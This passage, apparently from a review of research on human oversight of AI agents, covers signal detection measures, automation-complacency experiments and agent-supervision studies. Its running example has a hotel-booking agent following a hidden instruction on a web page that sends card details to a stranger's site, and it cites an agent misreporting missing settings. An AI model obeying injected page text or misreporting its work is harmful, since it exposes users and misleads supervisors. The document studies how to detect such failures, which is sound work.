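| The agent has dropped the filter | Hit | Miss |
| The filter is still on | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of real errors. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead defines a hit as accepting correct advice from an AI and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. A person who accepted everything would have a false-alarm rate of 100% under that paper's definitions and zero under the definitions in the table.

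### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory describes how people decide when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the standard version. For the hotel agent, this version assumes that each booking seems more or less suspicious to the supervisor. Faulty bookings seem more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some correct ones look odd, so the two groups overlap. The supervisor flags a booking when its suspiciousness passes a threshold, called the criterion.

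Two numbers describe the supervisor:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average faulty booking and the average correct one as the supervisor perceives them. A d' of 0 means the supervisor can't tell faulty bookings from correct ones. The criterion, c, is 0 for someone who favours neither answer, negative for someone quick to flag errors and positive for someone reluctant to flag them. Some papers omit the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses the sign of c.

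Suppose Dina and Emil each review the same number of finished hotel bookings, 100, of which 50 contain a planted error. Dina flags 45 of the 50 faulty bookings and 15 of the 50 correct ones. Emil flags 35 of the faulty bookings and 5 of the correct ones. Both judge 80 of the 100 bookings correctly.

| | Dina | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| d' | 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.80 | 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.80 |
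| c | −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.52) = −0.38 | −0.5 × (0.52 − 1.28) = 0.38 |

They are equally good at telling faulty bookings from correct ones, but Emil needs more evidence before he flags a booking. As a result, he misses three times as many errors.

Their accuracy is equal only because half the bookings are faulty. If 10 in 100 were faulty and they kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, Dina would be right 72% of the time and Emil 88%. Someone who approved every booking would beat them both with 90%. Dina would miss one error and raise 27 false alarms, while Emil would miss three and raise nine. Dina's approach is then better only if a missed error does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible if the error gives card details to a stranger, but less so if it makes the walk to the venue slightly longer.

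The formulas need a correction when H or F is 0 or 1, which happens often in small studies, because z is then infinite. A common remedy adds 0.5 to both the hit and false-alarm counts, and 1 to both the number of faulty cases and the number of correct ones. With this correction, a supervisor who catches all 5 planted errors and raises no false alarms on 20 correct bookings has a d' of 3.4. If the supervisor misses one of the five errors, d' drops to 2.7. With so few errors, d' is a rough measure of any one person, and this affects how many errors and participants a study needs.

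### Why the distinction matters for oversight

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the supervision of AI. Langer and colleagues argue that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, meaning both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They separate sensitivity, or how well people can detect errors, from response bias, or people's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either.

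Their research framework doesn't show how well people detect errors, but it helps identify what needs fixing. A larger filter box on the hotel site might raise sensitivity. An employer who complains whenever someone interrupts an agent would probably change only response bias. A trace display that put a red border around every page might raise the hit rate just by making people quicker to suspect errors on any page, and a designer who counted only hits would mistake this for an improvement.

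The two kinds of problem also have different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their response bias changes, not because they become worse at seeing faults. Response bias also partly explained why radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. Someone reviewing a finished trace could do the same, but live monitoring rarely leaves time for a second pass.

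Help from an AI can shift the criterion without changing accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity (d') did not differ significantly between the groups. But the criterion (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower among people who saw recommendations than among those without help, so they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different, and Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they don't report testing whether recommendations shifted experts and novices equally.

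In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the trace itself, but their supervisors were five language models, not people. The models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. A customer review that exposed the problem was always visible, and some recommendations also came with an account of the checks behind them. When nothing linked the reviews to particular restaurants, adding a detailed account lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. The models still caught nearly all the errors, but they wrongly rejected 60% of the correct recommendations, up from 39%. Their criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59, meaning they had become more inclined to reject. The researchers calculated that the detailed account was worth adding only if a missed error was about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

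Because the hit rates are so close to 100%, d' depends heavily on the correction for extreme values, and the experiment can't show whether a long trace would hide subtler errors. It also can't show that people would react the same way.

### When errors are rare

Most steps an agent takes are probably correct, and this makes false alarms a bigger problem than the false-alarm rate suggests. Suppose a supervisor judges every step, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 1% of steps contain an error. In 10,000 steps there are 100 errors, of which the supervisor flags 80. The supervisor also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct steps, or 495. The share of flags that are real is

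80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

So about six out of seven flags are false alarms. They also add up over a run. If each correct step has an independent 5% chance of drawing a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a clean 40-step run is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because a supervisor who distrusts a website may flag several steps on it in a row. The false alarms would then cluster in fewer runs.

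The supervisor could decide to flag only what looks seriously wrong. To interrupt no more than 10% of clean 40-step runs, the supervisor would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.26% per step. If d' stayed the same, the hit rate would fall from 80% to about 38%. Three in five flags would point to real errors, but the supervisor would miss most errors. Reducing false alarms without missing more errors requires higher sensitivity, which might come from a better display, more training or fewer things to check.

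This arithmetic assumes that d' stays the same however rare errors are, and that the supervisor changes the criterion only deliberately. Experiments on rare targets suggest that people may not search as well for things they seldom find. Even if rarity had no effect on how well people search, the share of flags that are correct in a laboratory study where half the runs contain errors would not carry over to everyday use.

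### Delay, location and diagnosis

In live monitoring, a supervisor may flag an error too late. If the supervisor flags the hotel agent's step 27 error at step 30, they can still protect the card. By step 37, they may be able to stop the payment, but the partner site already has the card details. Researchers therefore need to record whether the flag came before the first irreversible step, and how long it took in both steps and seconds. They should measure this delay from when the error becomes visible in the trace, since no supervisor can react to it earlier.

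Average delay can be misleading because it leaves out errors that people never flagged. Suppose people catch five of ten errors with one display, each after two steps. With a second display, they catch the same five just as quickly, plus three more after eight steps each. The second display is clearly better, but its average delay is longer, at 4.25 steps instead of 2. Comparing the share of all errors that people have flagged by each step avoids this problem.

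It can be hard to say which step contains the error. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) labelled the step at which each failed run went wrong, ignoring earlier mistakes that the agent had later corrected. It then compared automated monitors by how many failures each could detect while keeping wrongful stops below 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. The limit is sensible because a monitor that stopped every run immediately would otherwise get a perfect score. But ignoring corrected mistakes can be unfair to a human supervisor, who would be right to flag a missing filter at step 14 even if the agent would have restored it at step 16. A study could count such flags separately instead of treating them as false alarms.

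A supervisor can also stop the agent at the right moment for the wrong reason, such as shabby-looking hotel photographs. To check for this, researchers can ask the supervisor which step went wrong and what was wrong with it. Chen and colleagues counted "right-reason" hits, in which the model named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, and found that 98% of hits qualified. When people write their answers, two raters should score them independently, without knowing which display each person used. A supervisor who notices the stranger's payment form only at step 36 but explains the problem correctly should get credit for the diagnosis, even though they placed the error nine steps late.

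### Successful intervention

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists detecting wrong outputs and overriding them as measures of oversight, and treats situation awareness as one of the human factors behind it. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

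*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two standards for judging whether human oversight has a positive impact: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. In the experiment, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings with advice from an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. At first, the participants were right 81% of the time, so they failed the first standard. Later they met it by doing better than the AI, but they failed the second because they did worse than they had done unaided. The unaided results come from the half of the group who gave their own answer before seeing the advice.

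Participants overruled some of the AI's wrong answers, but only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable. A supervisor may correct one bad step without realizing that the agent is no longer trustworthy, so a study of longer use should measure both whether people correct individual errors and whether they notice a decline in reliability.

With software agents, researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without an intervention. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses replays of agent runs to calculate how much damage a supervisor prevented. Its supervisors were AI models, and a false alarm meant intervening in a run that would have succeeded. The model that raised the most false alarms did so in 8 of 25 successful runs, with almost no effect on the results. False alarms may do more harm in other settings, such as hotel booking, where someone else may take the last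 room while a supervisor checks a correct booking.

Stopping the agent isn't always the best response either. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Later, the agent reported that some login settings were missing when it had already seen them in the code. After the first mistake, a supervisor could take over, check the agent's later claims more closely or let it continue. Checking more closely seems reasonable, but a study that recorded only whether the supervisor stopped the agent would count that response as a miss.

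### Confidence

A supervisor who is wrongly confident probably won't look again or ask for help, as an unsure one could. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible symptoms. When participants missed these defects, they were often highly confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on how often they were right.

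People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 90% of the judgements they make with 90% confidence are correct. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Someone who is always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time scores

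0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

which is no better than answering "50%" every time.

Calibration can't replace the hit rate. If 90% of bookings are correct, a supervisor who approves them all with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated and catches nothing. A more informative measure compares people's confidence when they miss an error with their confidence when they approve correct work. If the two are the same, asking people how sure they are won't identify which approvals need a second look.

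### Where the model fits badly

To apply signal detection theory, someone must decide which cases contain an error. That is easy when the refundable filter has disappeared, but people can disagree about whether a hotel two kilometres away is "near" the venue. Langer, Baum and Schlicker acknowledge that judging unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells software for selecting job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether a supervisor at an employer using the software must accept that standard. If the supervisor applies a different one, flagging the same decision can count as a hit under one standard and a false alarm under the other.

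Researchers can avoid the dispute by planting only errors that nobody would contest, but then they learn little about questionable assumptions, which are common in agents' work. They could instead score supervisors against requirements that users wrote down before the agent started. This makes it harder for standards to shift during the run, but it doesn't help with requirements that users think of only when they see the result.

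The model also works best when people make one judgement about each separate case. Someone watching an agent sees a continuous stream, so it is unclear how many correct rejections they make by staying silent. Suppose a supervisor raises one false alarm during a clean run of 40 steps that lasts four minutes. The false-alarm rate is 2.5% per step, or 0.4% per second. With the same hit rate, d' would be about 0.7 higher if researchers counted seconds instead of steps. Studies can be compared only if they count the same unit, and false alarms per run or per hour may be easier to interpret.

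Evidence also builds up from step to step. An unfamiliar web address at step 27 may be slightly suspicious, and a badly designed payment form a few steps later more so. A supervisor who waits for the second clue may make a better judgement but has less time to act. Asking supervisors to rate their suspicion after each step would show how it grows, and researchers could use the ratings to plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at several thresholds. This receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve gives a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on one threshold. But the repeated question would encourage people to look for errors.

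Finally, d' assumes that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for faulty and correct work. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal spread especially doubtful, and it can't be tested with yes-or-no answers. It is particularly doubtful for traces, where some errors are obvious and others barely visible. A supervisor who catches every false report of success but no omissions could have an overall hit rate of 50%, which describes neither kind of error. Reporting a hit rate for each kind would show the difference.

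## Experiments with aircraft, robots and other automation

Psychologists and engineers studied how people supervise machines long before machines could write commentary on their own work. In a typical experiment, volunteers use a simulator while software does part of the work. The software fails at a planned moment, and the experimenter records whether the volunteers notice, how soon, and how well they cope. Some researchers also asked questions to measure situation awareness, but many measured only detection or performance and inferred situation awareness from the results.

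### Out of the loop

An operator is "out of the loop" when automation makes the decisions and the operator only watches. Such an operator may handle a failure worse than someone who had been doing the job all along. This could happen because the operator stops paying attention, takes in information without working anything out, or gets less feedback because the automation has come between the operator and the task.

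In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared levels of automation in a navigation task using an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. The levels ranged from people deciding alone to the program deciding everything, with intermediate levels in which people could approve or veto its choices. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the expert system failed, and awareness suffered less when people had kept more control. People under full automation still perceived the facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

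This result should carry over to activity traces, because it depends on who makes the decisions rather than on whether the information is shown as dials or sentences. People have to compare prices and conditions to choose a hotel room themselves, but they can read every action line while an agent chooses without making that comparison. They could easily know that the agent has sorted the list without realizing how that changed the results. The slower decisions matter less, at least for agents that, unlike a car, can wait while their supervisor thinks.

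### Missed failures

The best-known experiments on missed failures are the two in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which tested 40 people. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes in detail what appears to be the first of them.

In that experiment, 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They kept a circle on target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge drifted away from its normal position. Usually the software detected this, lit a red warning and fixed the fault. When the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Participants knew that the software was not completely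 reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

For some participants, the software's reliability was constant: it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block. For the others, it alternated between those two levels, so both groups had the same number of software failures to catch on average. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable-reliability group caught significantly more failures in all eleven later blocks. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still did worse than the other group.

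The researchers could rule out some simple explanations. Both groups had been good at watching the gauges without the software, and the more successful group did not neglect the joystick or the fuel. In the second experiment of the 1993 paper, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied.

These experiments measured whether people detected faults and did not measure their awareness. "Complacency" is therefore an interpretation of the missed faults, and Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still applies: the word merely relabels them. A person with three tasks may look less often at the one that software handles because that seems a sensible use of time. The loss of detection was still real, and it appeared when people had other tasks to do.

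That makes the finding highly relevant to agents, since people often start one so they can do something else. A review of driving research, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), similarly reports that drivers who do other tasks have worse situation awareness with automation than when driving manually. Automation also gives drivers more opportunity to look away, though how much more they do so seems to vary. Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025) reports that only some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

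The detection rates are unlikely to transfer to traces. Every fault in the simulator looked the same, a pointer away from the centre of its scale, and participants had practised spotting it. The hotel agent's supervisor has no single pattern to look for. The missing tick at step 14 looks nothing like the unfamiliar address at step 27, and an action the agent omits does not appear in the trace at all.

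It is harder to say whether an agent resembles the constant or the variable automation. An agent may do well on one website and badly on the next, which seems like variable reliability. But people in the simulator could learn that the software was erratic only from failures they noticed, and a supervisor who never discovers the non-refundable booking learns nothing from it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, also point out that an agent that retains memories changes from one week to the next, even without an announced update. They argue that opacity, adaptation and delegation to other agents undermine the operator's mental model and leave less time to intervene, so an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight. They reviewed 240 testing practices but did not assess methods for measuring supervision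 itself, so their conclusion about oversight is an argument, not an experimental result.

The 1992 report also contains a more reassuring experiment. Eighteen people did the same three tasks by hand, then had software take over one of them for ten minutes, then took it back. They showed no lasting loss of performance afterwards and did not differ significantly from a comparison group of six who never had automation. The average coding request lasts about four minutes, so supervising a single short run may not greatly reduce a person's ability to take over either. But participants did not supervise the software especially well during those ten minutes. It occasionally made small errors, and when the experimenters asked afterwards, participants reported 50% of the errors in the joystick task, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. These figures reflect forgetting as well as missed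 errors, because participants had to remember the errors until asked.

### How much the automation does

Automation can take over more or less of a task, and researchers call this amount the degree of automation. It rises as software handles later stages of the task or does more at each stage. For example, a travel program might only hide the hotels that don't meet the user's conditions, or it might also judge which remaining hotel fits best, choose one, or make the booking.

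In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Three of the four researchers had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

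| Outcome | Studies | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit is clearer than the drawbacks. Of the eleven studies of awareness, five suggested a loss with more automation, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. The awareness measure also combined SAGAT and SART scores with errors such as following the automation's bad advice, on the reasoning that people who make such errors can't have realized the automation was wrong. This is the circular inference that critics of situation awareness object to. The −0.29 average therefore reflects both detection and awareness, and nobody can separate the two using the average alone.

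The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Among six studies that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is weak evidence, because only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

Agents that book rooms and edit files are well past the boundary, because they both choose actions and carry them out. If the finding holds, an agent that presented three rooms and let the user pick one would leave the user better prepared for a failure than an agent that did everything. However, the automation in this part of the meta-analysis failed completely, so people knew they had to take over. When the hotel agent loses the filter, it keeps working, and the supervisor gets no sign that anything has failed. The results therefore apply better to a user who has to finish an abandoned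 booking than to one who has to notice a bad one.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect more realistically, with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. A computerized system helped the operators run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. More automation did not make the operators significantly worse at handling failures, and it improved their scores on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

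Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the plant failed rather than the automation. A valve stuck open while the procedure system kept working, and automation that helps people manage faults might well help when a fault occurs. The equivalent for a hotel agent would be a booking site that went down while the agent worked properly.

Another objection is that the awareness measure asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, just as a user can know that refundability matters without noticing that the filter is gone. The remaining objections are that the experiment did not measure routine performance, that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did suggest they were more out of the loop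 with more automation.

The first two objections are strong enough that the nuclear experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. The ratings are weaker evidence for the effect, since they record what operators thought and not what they knew or did. But the original evidence is still not very representative, because only three of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used experts and most used students. In a separate reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experimental data can't be used to deduce how people will perform with complex systems.

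The gap between students and experts may matter less for agents than for power stations. Most people who ask an agent to book a hotel have no training in supervising it, so they resemble the students more than the nuclear operators. But the student experiments may overstate the difficulties of a professional developer who reviews an agent's code all day.

### Rare errors

In the gauge experiment, it made no significant difference whether the constant automation missed two or seven faults in ten minutes. This is surprising because people are usually worse at finding things that rarely occur. The comparison involved few participants, so it may have missed an effect.

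In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched images for tools hidden among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase the prevalence effect. The images were no harder when tools were rare, but people who rarely found anything tended to give up the search sooner.

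In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that making targets rare mainly shifted people's criterion and left their sensitivity about the same. People missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms. This supports the assumption in the earlier arithmetic that d' stays constant when errors are rare, but not the assumption that a supervisor's criterion moves only by choice. Telling people to be careful may not be enough to move the criterion back. Several attempts to correct it failed, but short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, which is one reason to plant known threats in airport screening.

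*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the tendency to miss rare targets mostly disappeared when people could change their answers. This suggested that they had often seen the target but pressed "no" out of habit, which is less worrying than failing to see it. Later experiments with more difficult images still found many misses when people could correct themselves, so these hasty responses explain only some of the effect.

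How much of this applies to a trace depends on the error. Looking for the missing tick at step 14 is close to a visual search, and a supervisor who has checked fifty screenshots without finding a problem will probably check the next one less thoroughly. Judging whether the partner site at step 27 is legitimate is less like a visual search, because the address is in plain view. The supervisor could still be more willing to accept an innocent explanation when errors are rare, but image-search experiments don't test that. Being able to go back helps only until the agent does something irreversible.

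If an agent makes errors in half of a study's runs, participants may be more alert than users whose agents fail once in a hundred runs. The study's hit rate would then be higher than the rate at which those users catch errors.

### Displays based on the three levels of awareness

If supervisors lose awareness because automation does the thinking, a display might restore some of it by showing what the automation is thinking. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, sets out what such a display should contain. Each level of information is meant to support one of Endsley's levels of awareness. Applied to step 27 of the hotel booking, the model would ask for something like this:

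| Level | What the display should give | Example after step 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The agent's goal, status, plan and current action | Booking the cheapest refundable room; now on a partner site |
| 2. Comprehension | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | Left the hotel's site because text on the page said to; the user did not ask for this |
| 3. Projection | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | Will enter card details on this site in nine steps; has not confirmed that the room is refundable |

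Ordinary traces cover the first level best. Their commentary covers some of the second, but they include little of the third beyond the initial plan.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended two plans and marked one as better. In three of the eight missions in each block, its preferred plan was wrong because it had not accounted for outside information such as the commander's intentions. Participants used three versions of the display. The first gave basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also included projections and uncertainty. Performance and trust increased as the display gave more information, but workload and response time did not.

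This is encouraging evidence about decisions, though the outcomes measured were performance, trust, workload and usability, not situation awareness. The conditions also favoured catching errors, because the agent was wrong in more than a third of missions, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, and each mission required them to choose a plan. Someone watching an agent book a hotel in forty steps may have no choice to make and only one or two errors to find.

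The RoboLeader experiments had less consistent results. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong, and people accepted or rejected each one. The researchers compared three levels of access to the agent's reasoning and counted how often people accepted bad suggestions and rejected good ones. They also tracked people's eye movements and asked questions to test each level of situation awareness.

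In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept its suggestions complacently. When the researchers added information that made the situation more ambiguous, complacency increased again, performance fell, and participants' trust became less well matched to the agent's reliability. In the second experiment, participants could also see information about the suggested alternative route. Access to the agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and individual differences seemed to matter more.

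The pattern may arise because an agent's reasons help most when people have no other evidence. Participants in the second experiment could check the alternative route themselves, but for those in the first, the agent's reasons were the best evidence about it. This interpretation is tentative because the two versions ran as separate experiments with different people. A trace resembles the second experiment, because a browser view lets supervisors check the commentary. More commentary may do little for someone who is already reading the page, and vague or confusing commentary might do harm.

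The wider literature is more positive. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) systematically reviewed experiments on agent transparency and found promising effects on awareness and performance, generally without extra workload. However, according to reviews cited in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, most studies report only total awareness scores, so it is often unclear whether a display helped people see what was happening, understand it or predict what would happen next.

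A more basic reason for caution in applying these results to language-model agents is that a model's commentary is not guaranteed to describe how the agent reached its suggestion. In experiments like these, researchers design the explanations in advance and can make sure that they do. A hotel agent that hasn't recognized the sentence on the web page as an instruction from a stranger is unlikely to produce the second row of the table. Matching information to the three levels should still be useful, but the benefits that researchers measured depended on the explanations being true.

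### Robot teams, swarms and vehicles

Recent experiments with robots are closer to agent supervision in one respect, because people oversee machines that act on their own and intervene only occasionally. In two of these experiments, researchers stopped the task and asked participants factual questions.

In a study of robot swarms, Wattearachchi and colleagues found a stronger link between awareness and performance than most studies have. Operators had five minutes for each task and answered 28 SAGAT questions during two pauses. In their second attempt, operators with higher SAGAT scores got their robots closer to the target. The correlation between score and remaining distance was −0.61, much stronger than the average of 0.26 in Bakdash's meta-analysis. It was −0.64 for perception, −0.60 for projection and only −0.32 for comprehension. Operators' self-ratings on SART did not correlate significantly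 with distance.

The true correlation is probably weaker than −0.61. Wattearachchi and colleagues concentrated on the second attempt partly because it had more significant correlations, which favours chance results in the same way as the filtering that Bakdash criticized. Performance also did not improve consistently between attempts. The median distance from the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres when hazards appeared at random, but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres when hazards moved.

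The weak result for comprehension may reflect the task, since an operator who knows where the robots and hazards are, and where they will be in a few seconds, knows most of what matters. Supervising an agent that books a hotel depends much more on understanding what the information means, so the swarm results aren't a good reason for a designer to concentrate on perception and projection. The contrast between SAGAT and SART seems more likely to carry over, because a person can miss a fact without realizing it whether it was on a map or in a paragraph.

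Dallas and colleagues' experiment with two self-driving vehicles tests whether a better record of past work improves later supervision. The simulation paused five times per trial for SAGAT questions, which measure situation awareness, with a maximum score of 30. The average score rose from 22 before the review of past work to 24 after it, a borderline statistically significant increase. The gains were 19% with the annotated replay, 10% with the plain recording and 20% with the spoken account, and did not differ significantly.

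The annotated replay's apparent advantage came from 28 people who had started with below-average scores, and even among them the difference was not significant. Dallas and colleagues acknowledge that no group tried again without a review, so practice could explain the general improvement. People with unusually low scores also tend to do better the next time, whatever happens in between. The experiment therefore gives little reason to assume that an annotated trace of an agent's work will teach people more than a plain one. It also didn't test whether annotations help people find errors in the trace they are reading, because participants used the replay to prepare for a new task.

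The 2026 comparison of ground and aerial vehicles used only self-ratings. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They had camera views, a vest that vibrated to indicate where each hazard was, or both. With cameras only, the average SART score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, which could also face hazards from above or below. Participants rated the drone as more demanding and felt they understood the situation less well.

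With the vest only, the screens were dark, yet average scores were higher than with the cameras, at 23.7 for the car and 21.5 for the drone. The vest may have helped people learn more about the hazards, or it may have given them less to deal with, so that they felt more in command of the little they knew. After each trial, participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards. The accuracy of those reports could have shown which explanation was right, but *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* does not give it. The same doubt would apply to a trace display that replaced screenshots with a short, calm summary. Supervisors might rate their awareness more highly because the summary helped them understand the agent's work, or because it removed details that would have worried them.

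## Experiments in which people watch an agent work

Agents often do better with a person's help, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite supporting studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI. But CowPilot asks for help when it gets stuck, so its users don't have to discover the problem themselves. The hotel agent never gets stuck, so it will continue unless a supervisor is alert enough to stop it.

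Several recent experiments put people in roughly that position with agents built on language models. They mostly measured what people did, such as stopping a bad action or fixing a defect, or how they rated their own awareness and confidence. The results are therefore better evidence about detection and opinion than about situation awareness in the strict sense.

### Four oversight strategies on live websites

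In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites. This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested language models as supervisors. They compared four oversight strategies, describing each by how the person and the agent divide the work (delegation structure) and how involved the person is (engagement level).

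The researchers separately measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often people corrected one once it was visible. The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred.

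The hotel booking suggests why a plan might have this effect. A user who reads the plan beforehand could add "check that the refundable filter is on before choosing a room", which would probably prevent the error at step 14. The user could not remove the hidden instruction from the plan, because the agent has not read the hotel's page yet. When the agent reaches that page at step 27, the user has to recognize the problem from the trace, like someone who never saw a plan.

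Approving a plan might even make the user less watchful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That shortcut fails when something the agent reads while working leads it to depart from the plan.

No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. Participants' ratings would therefore be little help to a designer choosing a strategy.

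The qualitative results are more useful. Whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether a risky moment "became legible as requiring judgment during execution". In terms of situation awareness, a supervisor can perceive that the agent has opened the partner site without comprehending that nothing in the request called for it. A more prominent pause button wouldn't give that person a reason to press it.

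This supports the view that comprehension is often the step that fails when people supervise agents. But interviews and observations are worse than a SAGAT question at distinguishing people who saw an action and thought it harmless from people who never took it in. People who learn afterwards that an action was risky may also misremember what they thought at the time.

### Problems that never surface

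Researchers can score an intervention only if a problem occurred, which complicates any comparison between a strategy that prevents problems and one that leaves people to catch them.

Suppose 100 people each supervise one hotel booking without seeing a plan, and the agent makes a serious error in 90 of the bookings. Half the errors are obvious and half are subtle. The supervisors stop 60% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Another 100 people review the plan first, and their changes prevent 30 of the obvious errors. They spot the remaining errors no better or worse than the first group.

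| | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors that occur | 45 | 15 |
| Subtle errors that occur | 45 | 45 |
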